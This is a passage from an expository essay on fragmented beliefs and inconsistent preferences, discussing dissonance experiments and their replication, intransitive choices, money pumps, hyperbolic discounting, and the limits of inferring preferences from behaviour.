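The rows have to distinguish tasks as well as times and places. In a case that Egan takes from Stalnaker, a man plays excellent chess while giving his friends sincere but terrible advice about their games. He is using one body of information at that moment to move his own pieces and another to talk about chess.

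Elga and Rayo think we should say that a person believes something only if her table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief. It isn't enough for the information to appear somewhere in the table. So the table can contain everything we need to predict the witness's choices, even if there is no good answer to whether she believes that the man had a beard.

### Whether fragments explain anything

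Norby thinks that talk of fragments just redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Someone who believes in fragments can say that Magellan will act as if something is true if he believes it and the fragment containing that belief is active. Norby replies that if "active" means only that Magellan is acting on the beliefs in the fragment, then the rule is just that he acts as if something is true when he acts as if it is true.

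Psychologists could make the rule informative by discovering when people use particular beliefs. For example, someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it after seeing "Sal_". But Norby thinks these discoveries would provide the whole explanation, and the fragments would add nothing.

A weaker rule would be that people act on each of their beliefs in some circumstances. Norby replies that people also act on things they don't believe in some circumstances. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but to avoid interrupting, you act as if it were for the length of the conversation.

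Elga and Rayo answer that a table explains behaviour by revealing a pattern in it, as long as the table doesn't have too many rows. If two rows fit a hundred of Magellan's directions, we can also use them to predict the next one. A table with a hundred rows would only list what he had said. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why he has those two patterns.

*The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) gives a better reply, because it treats fragments as real, separate stores in memory. On their view, a person usually searches and updates one store at a time. If a store contains two contradictory beliefs, she will try to resolve the conflict, but she may never notice a contradiction between stores. She can also have copies of a belief in several stores, and the more copies she has, the harder it is to change her mind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think this is why people resist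 learning that they are stupid or bad more than they resist learning a surprising fact about arithmetic.

They also suggest that people first search their memory by where they learned something. Suppose Magellan read the directions of both streets off a map in the library, and a bus driver later told him that the streets are parallel. Sitting in the library, or remembering another street on the map, should bring back both directions but not the driver's remark. We could predict this without watching him direct anyone, so "active" would no longer just mean "guiding his behaviour". Norby can allow that each belief has its own cues, but that alone gives us no reason to expect the two directions to come back together.

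Some evidence suggests that memories do group in this way. Almut Hupbach and colleagues had people memorise 20 everyday objects presented in a distinctive setting, such as a blue basket, and then a second set laid out on a table. Before showing the second set, the researchers took some people back to the same room and reminded them of the first. These people later included many objects from the second set when recalling the first, but didn't include objects from the first when recalling the second. People who got no reminder and learned the second set in a different room made fewer mistakes, equally in both directions. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the reminder reopened the first store, so the new objects went into it.

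This result is about remembering objects, and beliefs about streets may not work the same way. A network of associated memories might produce the same result. Norby denies that such a network would count as a set of fragments, because two beliefs can be closely linked in one respect and not in another.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum base their case for contradictory beliefs partly on a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert. Participants read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began, and the sixth said there had been none. Ten minutes later, 90% of the people who had seen the correction still referred to these materials when answering questions about the fire. One explained why it had spread so fast by writing "Oil fires are hard to put out." Yet over 90% could recall the correction.

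Bendaña and Mandelbaum think participants believed both the original message and the correction. Participants may instead have stopped believing the original message but had no other answer to give. Someone asked what caused the toxic fumes might write "burning paint" for the same reason that you might go along with the gold tooth. The evidence that they still believed the original message would be more convincing if they had bet their own money that there was paint in the room.

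In a third experiment, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked them again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that people must have drawn on different information each time, since otherwise the second guess would only have added errors. That seems plausible, but someone could also draw on different information by searching a single store carelessly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit they see no important difference between two stores and one store that a person can only partly search.

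Norby's objection is therefore strong against anyone who attributes fragments to Magellan only after seeing what he does. It is weaker if we can use where he is and where he learned something to predict whether he will remember it. The experiments suggest that we sometimes can, though they don't show that the mind has separate compartments.

### Whether it is ever better to be fragmented

Egan argued in *Seeing and believing* that fragmentation could be useful even to someone with unlimited processing power, if some of his beliefs come from unreliable sources. So the inability to keep everything in mind at once may not be the only reason people are fragmented.

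Suppose Magellan walks into a dim shed, immediately mistakes a coil of rope for a snake, and jumps back. If everything he believed guided everything he did, he might also conclude that his neighbour was wrong to say there were no snakes in the area, and stop trusting her about other things. If the belief stays in one fragment of his mind, it can make him jump without causing further mistakes. Thinking faster would not stop the mistake from spreading, and might spread it more quickly.

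Egan's argument is about minds that can't help forming definite beliefs from what they perceive, and he thinks human minds are partly like this. Someone who could replace his snap judgements with sensible credences would have less reason to be fragmented. If he thought there was a 5% chance of a snake, for example, he would have good reason to jump without believing there was one.

Fragmentation can also do harm by isolating true beliefs. The man who tried to check his email during a power cut would have done better if he had been able to use what he knew about electricity. In Egan's example, a driver who knows both New Brunswick and Baltimore can safely ignore what she knows about New Brunswick while driving around Baltimore, but it would be a disaster if she could remember only New Brunswick.

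### The preface paradox

Magellan would presumably change his mind if he noticed his beliefs conflicted. In 1965, David Makinson described a case in which it seems reasonable to keep conflicting beliefs even after noticing the conflict. In Lai's version, Anna has written a history book and believes every claim in it after years of study. But she knows she makes mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one claim is false. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

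Suppose the book makes 300 claims, and Anna is 99% confident of each. If the claims' errors are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. She should therefore be about 95% confident that the book contains a mistake. Peter Klein argued that inconsistent beliefs like these can be reasonable when there are very many of them, and that holding them can show a willingness to consider new evidence.

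Lai disagrees, and argues that Anna does not rationally hold inconsistent beliefs. He says the requirement to be consistent applies only to a person with one unified set of beliefs, so it doesn't apply to Anna if her beliefs are in fragments. If they are unified, she can bring to mind every claim in the book along with her reasons for it, so she has no good reason to believe that one of the claims is false.

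Neither half of this argument is convincing. Even if Anna doesn't have to be consistent, her beliefs can't all be true. Remembering all her evidence wouldn't make the evidence perfect. Lai worries that if Anna has to allow for evidence she has never seen, nobody can rationally believe anything about the world. But Anna can expect to find one or two mistakes among 300 claims and still be 99% confident that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989.

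Anna's case is also quite different from Magellan's. When beliefs can't all be true, their chances of being false must add up to at least 1. For Anna's 300 claims, they add up to 300 × 0.01 = 3, so she can be very confident of every claim and of the preface too. Magellan has only three beliefs, so he can't coherently be very confident of all of them.

So a single coherent set of credences can represent Anna but not Magellan. Her beliefs are inconsistent, but she isn't fragmented, and she can be aware of them all at once. To show that someone is fragmented, we need to find that she relies on a belief in one situation and on its opposite in another, not just that some of her beliefs must be false.

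### Davidson's argument for a divided mind

Donald Davidson argued in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) that we cannot make sense of irrationality unless we treat the mind as divided into parts.

1. When someone is irrational, one of her mental states causes another without being a reason for it. In Davidson's example, a young man believes that he has a well-turned calf because he wishes he had one. The wish causes the belief, but it is no evidence for it.
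2. It is easy to understand how this could happen between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, my wish causes you to want a closer look. But my wish isn't your reason for wanting one.
3. We can therefore understand how it happens within one person if we suppose that her mind has parts. Each part is largely rational, and the parts can affect each other as two people might.

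Davidson didn't think that one part had to be conscious and the other unconscious, or that each had to be an agent in its own right.

The first step leaves out some kinds of irrationality. For example, the man went upstairs to check his email because his knowledge of the power cut didn't affect his plan. But the step fits wishful thinking well, and Davidson's argument would still be important if it explained only that.

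The second step is harder to accept, because one mental state often causes another without being a reason for it. A woman who smells chlorine may suddenly remember the friend she used to swim with. Davidson could reply that this isn't irrational, but it shows that such causes make sense within an undivided mind. Wishful thinking can make sense in the same way. Because the young man enjoys thinking about his legs, he might spend longer in front of flattering mirrors and forget the unflattering ones. Mele explains self-deception along these lines, and his account doesn't require a divided mind.

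Davidson might say that the wish and the belief count as being in different parts of the mind simply because one causes the other without being a reason for it. But then describing the mind as partitioned only redescribes what happened. Norby's objection to fragments would apply here too.

The argument is more persuasive about outright contradictions. If Magellan considered all three beliefs together and went on asserting them, we would start to wonder whether he knew what "parallel" meant. This suggests that something has to keep the beliefs apart for as long as he holds all three. But it could simply be that he has never thought about both streets while remembering that they are parallel. That doesn't mean his mind has lasting parts, let alone that those parts are subagents.

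### Whether people repair contradictions

Bendaña and Mandelbaum predict that when two contradictory fragments become active together, a person will merge them and either delete the weaker belief or move it elsewhere. They admit that this is speculative. Only deleting the belief would remove the contradiction. If Magellan saw a street map and then slowly went back to his old directions, he would have moved his old belief rather than deleted it.

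People sometimes leave contradictions unresolved even when all the conflicting information is recent. Craig Anderson and Kathryn Kellam had people imagine how being cautious might be related to firefighting, which led them to form an opinion about it. The researchers then showed them data that contradicted that opinion. The participants understood and accepted the data and relied on it to answer general questions, but they went back to their original opinion when asked about concrete cases. They may not have noticed the conflict, or may have noticed it but not cared enough to resolve it.

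In 1957, Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that inconsistency makes people uncomfortable and that they try to reduce the discomfort. The best-known test is an experiment that he and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Students spent an hour on dull tasks, such as putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards, everyone rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

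| Group (20 students in each) | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told nobody the tasks were enjoyable | −0.45 |
| Paid $20 to say so | −0.05 |
| Paid $1 to say so | +1.35 |

Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that students paid $20 could tell themselves they had lied for the money. A dollar wasn't enough to justify the lie, so students paid $1 felt more dissonance and reduced it by deciding the tasks had been fairly enjoyable.

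These students may not have had contradictory beliefs, because "The tasks were boring" and "I said they were enjoyable" can both be true. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think such cases do involve a contradiction if we include people's beliefs about themselves. For example, a recruit who has suffered through a brutal initiation into the Marines may reason unconsciously that only an idiot would go through it for a group she disliked, and that since she isn't an idiot, she must like the Marines. They support this by pointing out that people with low self-esteem don't show the usual effect. But if we can credit people with any belief about themselves that would create a contradiction, we can find one behind almost any change of attitude.

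Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that the students felt no discomfort and inferred their attitudes from their behaviour, as an observer would. An observer would think that a person who praises the tasks for only $1 probably means it, but that a person paid $20 might not. Bem's proposal is close to the view that people know their own minds by interpreting themselves.

Even if Festinger was right, people can reduce dissonance without correcting a mistake. A student who decides that turning pegs was fun makes his opinion match what he said by giving up an accurate one.

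### The 2024 replication

The 1959 experiment had only 20 students in each group, so a difference between two groups had to be about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. It followed a later version of the experiment, by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which people write an essay instead of lying to someone.

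Some participants wrote an essay arguing for higher tuition fees, a policy they opposed. The researchers tried to make half of them feel free to refuse and told the other half to write it. A third group freely chose to write about a neutral topic. If people change their attitudes to justify what they have freely done, those who chose to argue for higher fees should have become more favourable to them than those who had no choice.

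The two groups did not differ significantly. If the three groups were about the same size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as about a tenth of a standard deviation, so the effect of choice was probably very small or absent. The result was the same when the researchers excluded different participants, allowed for differences between laboratories or measured attitudes in another way.

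However, people who argued for higher fees ended up with different attitudes from those who wrote a neutral essay. Dissonance could explain this, but they may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments, which would not require any discomfort about being inconsistent.

Defenders of the theory can argue that the instructions failed to make people feel differently about their freedom. A student who is told to write an essay may still think he could have walked out. If both groups felt free, both would have felt dissonance, and comparing them would not test the theory. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers and colleagues discussed problems with the choice instructions and several other explanations that critics had suggested after seeing the results. They also noted that many earlier studies of dissonance had too few participants and didn't follow open-science practices.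 These weaknesses are a good reason to trust the replication more than the studies it contradicts, but they don't establish that the instructions worked.

An average of zero could also hide an effect that occurs only in some cultures. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* sets out a plan to look for this in data from 3,822 participants in 18 countries. The commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* looks outside the laboratory, at military conscription, fraternity initiations and religious groups whose prophecies failed. These experiences matter more to people than writing an essay does. But conscripts have little choice about joining, so if they came to like the army more, that would be hard to explain with any theory in which dissonance depends on free choice.

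The replication casts doubt on whether people adjust their attitudes to fit their freely chosen behaviour as reliably as textbooks suggest. It doesn't test what Magellan would do if someone put all three of his beliefs in front of him. To find out, a researcher could teach people the layout of an invented town. The lessons would take place in separate rooms, and some people would learn contradictory facts. If the researcher then asked them to draw a map, most would probably notice the contradiction. The more interesting test would be to take them back to each room a month later and ask them the way, to see whether their answers still conflicted.

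## Whether a person's choices fit one set of preferences

Even if Ruth's beliefs were all consistent, her preferences could still conflict. On Friday she prefers rechecking to writing, writing to going home, and going home to rechecking, so her preferences form a circle. Her preferences might also depend on how somebody asks about them, or change as a reward gets closer.

### The expected-utility theorem

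In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved exactly when one utility function can represent a person's preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem uses the four usual conditions for having one ordering of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses doubts about each condition.

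| Condition | What it requires | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them | She may be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty |
| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A | She may compare two cars by speed, but judge one of them against a third by safety |
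| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | She may think no chance of death is worth $10 (though she would cross a road to pick up $10) |
| Independence | If B is at least as good as A, it stays so when she mixes each with the same C at the same odds | Many people's choices in the Allais paradox |

There is a function *u* such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility if and only if her preferences meet all four conditions. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

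We can also use lotteries to measure *u*. Suppose Ruth would most like a holiday in Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set *u*(Amsterdam) = 0 and *u*(Cardiff) = 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then *u*(Bangkok) = 3/4. We could equally have set Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5, which would give Bangkok 4. Since the scale is arbitrary, we can't use her utilities to work out whether she wants to go to Cardiff more than Daniel does.

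The theorem doesn't prove that anyone's preferences meet the conditions, or that rational preferences must. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, for example, because they think it constrains only the judgements a person has formed. The theorem also doesn't prove that someone who meets the conditions calculates utilities, or even that she has a single centre of control. A committee of quarrelling members could meet the conditions if the same consistent member always got her way.

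The economist Maurice Allais found choices that break independence without seeming foolish. In this version, someone draws one of 100 tickets.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer 2 to 1 but 3 to 4. If they were maximising expected utility, the first preference would mean that

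*u*(2,400) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.33*u*(2,500) + 0.66*u*(2,400),

and so 0.34*u*(2,400) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.33*u*(2,500). The second preference implies exactly the opposite inequality, so no utility function fits both.

People often explain that they don't want to risk a certain $2,400, whereas in the second pair they might get nothing whichever option they choose. If getting nothing hurts more after turning down a sure thing, the two $0 outcomes are different, and describing them separately removes the conflict. This may be right for some people, but a theorist who can redescribe outcomes whenever preferences conflict could make anyone look consistent.

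### The money pump

The best-known argument for transitivity is that circular preferences can cost a person money. Suppose Ruth's manager has scheduled her to recheck on Friday and charges $1 for each change of plan. She prefers going home to rechecking, so she pays $1 to go home. She prefers writing to going home, so she pays another $1. She prefers rechecking to writing, so she pays a third dollar. She is back where she started and $3 poorer, although she wanted every swap. The manager could then repeat the cycle, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

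Ruth might avoid the loss by thinking ahead. Suppose she knows there will be three offers, and that the manager will stop as soon as she refuses one. If she reaches the third offer, she will accept it and end up rechecking. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to rechecking, while refusing it would let her go home, which she prefers. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and has paid only $1 for something she wanted.

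The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this objection with a more persistent trader. Suppose the manager makes all three offers whatever Ruth says, each time proposing the plan she prefers to her current one. She knows she will accept the last offer. If her plan is to go home when the second offer comes, refusing it will lead to writing and accepting it will lead to rechecking. She prefers rechecking, so she accepts. The same reasoning leads her to accept the first offer, as long as each preference is worth more than a dollar to her, so she loses $3 even though she thinks ahead.

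Ruth could also keep her money by resolving never to pay to get back to where she started. This seems sensible, but it makes her harder to predict, because she would no longer always choose the option she prefers from each pair.

The money pump argument shows, at most, that circular preferences are unwise. Few people ever meet a trader who would exploit such preferences, and someone with transitive preferences could still ruin herself by buying too many lottery tickets. The argument doesn't show whether anyone has circular preferences, a question psychologists have tried to settle by experiment.

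### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed five gambles to produce circular choices. Gamble *a* gave a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble had a chance of winning 1/24 higher and a prize 25 cents smaller than the one before, so *e* gave an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Students saw the prizes as numbers but the odds only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in the odds hard to judge. Tversky expected some students to choose the bigger prize when the odds were nearly equal, but the better odds when comparing *a* with *e*.

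Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. These eight then compared each pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier choices. One student chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *a* over *e* only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had circular majority choices, and for five of them the result was statistically significant by Tversky's test.

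Another student explained that he went by the prize when the gambles were close and by the odds when they were far apart. This accurately described what he had done, but he didn't realize that it made his preferences intransitive. When asked whether it might, he said he didn't think so.

Tversky wanted to find out whether he could reliably produce circular choices, not how common they are. The spacing of the gambles affected the result. Of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but 6 did when the odds were further apart and 8 when the prizes were closer together.

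### Changing preferences and circular ones

In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that Tversky's students might just have changed their minds from one trial to the next. Their example is an academic who always meets her student at whichever place is nearest to where she has just taught.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
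| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over many weeks, a person chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices are circular, although she has a clear ranking every day.

Changing rankings can't explain everything, however. If *P*(*x*,*y*) is how often someone chooses *x* over *y*, then any mixture of rankings must satisfy

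*P*(*x*,*y*) + *P*(*y*,*z*) − *P*(*x*,*z*) ≤ 1.

For the academic, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the most allowed. For someone who chose *x* over *y* 90% of the time, *y* over *z* 90% and *x* over *z* only 70%, it is 1.1, which is too high. He would have to rank *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* at once at least 80% of the time, so he should choose *x* over *z* at least that often.

For gambles *a*, *c* and *e*, the choices of the first of Tversky's students give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is over the limit. But he chose only 20 times from each pair, so the total could easily have been this far over the limit by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of the eight students broke the inequalities significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. One student broke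 the inequalities significantly, in two of the three sets. With 54 sets of results, we would expect two or three to do so by chance. *Risky decision making* mentions two other attempts to replicate Tversky's study that also failed to find his pattern.

These results are good evidence against the claim that Tversky's gambles usually make people's preferences circular, but they don't show that each person has a single preference ranking. The academic has three rankings of the meeting places, but we can still treat her as having a single aim because she always wants the shortest walk. If Ruth's ranking of her Friday plans changed every hour and nothing explained the changes, she would pass the same test, though no single ranking would predict what she would do next.

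Someone with circular preferences could also satisfy the inequality. Suppose Ruth's preferences are always circular, but run in one direction half the time and in the opposite direction the other half. She would choose each option in a pair half the time, so the left side of the inequality would be only 1/2.

Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, separated errors from preferences by asking the same questions more than once. Suppose Ruth really ranks A above B and B above C, but makes a mistake in 10% of her choices. When she sees a pair twice, she will contradict herself 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, so researchers can use her contradictions to estimate her error rate. Her mistakes will also make her choices from the three pairs circular about 9% of the time, but will produce the same circle twice less than 1% of the time. A repeated circle is therefore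 much better evidence of circular preferences than a single one. Birnbaum and Schmidt found that few people repeated a circle, and that everyone's true preferences could have been transitive.

Other gambles have produced circular choices more often. Suppose three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes. A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. They all pay $5 on average, but A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Anyone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay the higher prize will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries inspired by a paradox of this kind and found that circular preferences could be the most common pattern. Explanations that assumed transitive preferences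 but allowed choices to vary did not account for all of the cycles. So some people seem to have circular preferences about carefully chosen gambles, but there is much less evidence that they have them about most of what they choose.

### Consistency over many choices

People can also contradict themselves in choices that never offer the same two options twice. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) measured how close people came to maximising any utility function. In each of 25 rounds, 1,182 Dutch adults divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out only one account, chosen at random. Points cost more in one account than in the other, and the prices changed each round.

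Suppose that in one round Ruth can have up to 100 points in the first account, up to 50 in the second, or a proportional mix of the two. She takes 20 in the first and 40 in the second, though she could have had 50 and 25. In another round the limits are swapped, and she takes 40 and 20, though she could have had 25 and 50. In each round, she turned down an option with more points in both accounts than the one she chose in the other round. No utility function that counts more points as better could explain both choices.

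Choi and colleagues scored each person by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every such contradiction. Ruth's two choices would stop contradicting each other if both budgets were 20% smaller, so her score would be 0.8. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average.

A low score could come from slips of the mouse, conflicting rules of thumb, or preferences that change between rounds, and we can't tell which from the score alone. But the score seems to measure more than momentary carelessness. Households tended to have 15–19% more wealth for each standard deviation increase in the score of the person who managed their finances, even after the researchers adjusted for differences such as income and education. Random slips on one occasion would be unlikely to predict wealth, although something else about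 these people might explain both their scores and their wealth.

People can score high on consistency and still choose badly. Twenty-nine people almost always put all their points in the same account, even when points cost more there. This is perfectly consistent, but at those times they could have had more points, with the same chance of a payout, by using the other account. When the researchers used a test that also penalised such mistakes, the average score fell to 0.733.

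### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an inconsistency that is hard to explain as random error. They asked students to choose between pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

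Of the 173 students in the first experiment, 127 set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Most students never made the opposite reversal. Carelessness alone should have produced mistakes in both directions. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott found the effect even when people played for real money, though they had suspected it would disappear if people had enough reason to take the task seriously.

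People probably focus more on the chance of winning when they choose between bets, and more on the size of the prize when they name a price, because prizes and prices are both in dollars. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman concluded in 1990 that the reversals happened mainly because people overpriced the long shot, and that only about a tenth came from intransitive preferences.

A person could therefore have one transitive ranking of bets when choosing and another when pricing. If Ruth prices the long shot at $8 and the safer bet at $4 but would choose the safer one, a trader could sell her the long shot for $8, swap it for the safer bet and buy that back for $4. This resembles the crime witness who picks out thin men and describes a fat one, except that Ruth's preferences, rather than her beliefs, depend on the task. To predict what she will do, we would need to know whether she is choosing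 or pricing, as well as what the bets are.

### Preferences that change as a reward gets closer

Preferences can also reverse as time passes. One common model is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward of size *A* after a delay of *D* days the value

*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*),

where a larger *k* means less patience. The psychologist James Mazur fitted this formula to the choices of pigeons. Suppose Ruth has *k* = 1 per day, so that a reward loses half its value if she has to wait a single day for it. (Adults choosing between sums of money are usually far more patient.) She can have $50, or $100 four days later.

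| When she could have the $50 | Value of $50 | Value of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 50/1 = 50 | 100/5 = 20 |
| In ten days | 50/11 ≈ 4.5 | 100/15 ≈ 6.7 |

She would take the $50 if she could have it now, but when it is ten days away, she prefers to wait for the $100. She will keep planning to wait until the $50 is three days away, when both are worth 12.5 to her. After that, she will prefer the $50.

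Economists traditionally assumed exponential discounting, in which each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. Someone who discounts this way can be just as impatient, but she won't reverse her preference between two rewards. Adding ten days to both delays reduces both values by the same proportion, so the reward that was worth more still is.

A person who chooses $50 today over $100 in four days, and $100 in 14 days over $50 in ten, won't necessarily change her mind about waiting once the ten days have passed. The biologist Peter Sozou pointed out in 1998 that someone might reasonably discount hyperbolically if she didn't know how likely promised rewards were to fall through. If both rewards were still on offer ten days later, she would have learned that the promise was fairly safe, and could stick to her plan to wait. The economist Yoram Halevy asked people to make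 choices like these, then asked the same people again later. At least half of them chose consistently over time. About half of those who didn't had shown no special preference for immediate rewards when he compared their answers from a single day, so hyperbolic discounting isn't the only reason people change their minds.

### Successive selves, or a planner and doers

The psychiatrist George Ainslie describes this conflict as bargaining between a person's successive selves. Today, Ruth wants her self next week to wait for the $100, but she can't force that later self to do it. She can treat each choice as a precedent, though. If she gives in today, she has reason to expect that she will give in every time.

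Thinking of choices as precedents can change what she does, even if her discounting stays the same. Suppose that on each of four days she can have $60 at once or $100 the next day. Again with *k* = 1, the first choice on its own is between 60 and 100/2 = 50, so she takes the $60. But if she thinks she will make all four choices in the same way, taking the money at once is worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 and waiting is worth 50 + 33.3 + 25 + 20 = 128.3, so she should wait. Grouping the choices wouldn't change the decision of someone who discounted exponentially, because each later pair would favour the same option as the first. Ainslie thinks this is how willpower works, and why people make personal rules such as never drinking before dinner. It also explains why they look for exceptions. If Ruth can convince herself that a birthday doesn't count, she can drink without setting a precedent.

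In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed a different model, in which a person contains a planner and a series of doers. Each doer cares only about the present, while the planner cares about the person's whole life. They compared the planner to the owner of a firm trying to control its managers. The planner can limit what the doers can do or change what they want, for example by making them feel guilty about spending. Thaler and Shefrin used this model to explain why people joined Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid little or no interest and made it hard to withdraw money before December. Someone with a single consistent set of preferences would have no reason to give up interest in order to restrict access to her own savings.

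The main difference is that Ainslie gives no self lasting authority. His selves all discount in the same way and disagree only because they are at different distances from the reward. Thaler and Shefrin's planner has different aims from the doers and outlasts them. The two models also differ on the effects of a lapse. On Ainslie's account, one unexcused lapse can ruin a rule because it changes what Ruth expects of herself. A lock on her savings account should work just as well after a lapse as before. Both models allow people to use locks, so the better test is what happens to rules that depend on willpower alone. If a lapse with a good excuse did much less damage to these rules than one without, that would support Ainslie.

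Both models abandon the idea that one fixed ordering of preferences, applied at every moment, explains what a person does. But neither requires that several agents literally share Ruth's head. Ainslie trained pigeons that preferred a small immediate reward to a larger later one, and some of them learned to peck a key beforehand that stopped the small reward from becoming available. It would be odd to explain this by supposing that the pigeons had a separate planning agent inside them.

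### What behaviour cannot reveal about preferences

When Ruth takes the $50 after planning to wait for the $100, one observer may say she really wanted the $100 and gave in to temptation, while another may say she really wanted the $50 and her plan was wishful thinking. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone can't settle such disagreements. The paper is about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies to any observer.

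They represent what a person wants by a reward function *R*, which scores actions in each situation. A planner *p* (not Thaler and Shefrin's) turns these wants into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. The observer knows her behaviour, *p*(*R*), and has to work out both *p* and *R*. Even if he knows exactly what Ruth would do in every possible situation, at least four explanations fit her behaviour.

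| What Ruth wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Accurate accounts | Always does what serves this best |
| Inaccurate accounts | Always does what serves this worst |
| To do exactly what she does | Always succeeds |
| Nothing | Behaves this way regardless |

The first two are a perfect maximiser of *R* and a perfect minimiser of its opposite, −*R*. If rechecking scores 0.8 on *R* and signing the sheet unread scores 0.2, the maximiser rechecks. On −*R*, the scores are −0.8 and −0.2, so the minimiser also rechecks, because −0.8 is lower. They do the same thing in every situation, so more observation can't distinguish them. Asking Ruth what she wants doesn't help, because her answer is more behaviour that both explanations have to fit.

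It seems natural to reject the second explanation as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program for the first explanation becomes one for the second if we add two minus signs, so they are almost equally simple. A realistic account of Ruth would probably be longer than any of the four, because it would have to specify how strongly each of her biases affects her in each situation. So a preference for simplicity may count against the truth. (This last step is an argument from how complicated human biases seem to be, and they don't claim to have proved it. The comparison also assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a sufficiently strange one any explanation could be the shortest.)

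People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because some concern what counts as acting rationally.

The most common assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make their mistakes at random. Morris and colleagues relied on this when they estimated what mattered to people choosing homes. Their formula includes *β*, which measures how closely choices follow value. If *β* were negative and every weight changed sign, the formula would predict exactly the same choices, but a person who seemed to want a large home would really want a small one and keep choosing badly. They therefore had to assume that *β* was positive. That seems reasonable, but they couldn't have discovered it from the choices.

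An observer who assumes that mistakes are random can confuse a systematic mistake with a preference. If Ruth takes the $50 every time, he will conclude that she wants it more, however much she regrets it afterwards. He could instead assume that she may discount hyperbolically, and estimate her preferences and her impatience together. Owain Evans and colleagues have built models that do this. But the observer then has to decide in advance which patterns count as biases, and people disagree about that. In a study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Slovic and Tversky found that people differed over which answer to Allais's problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

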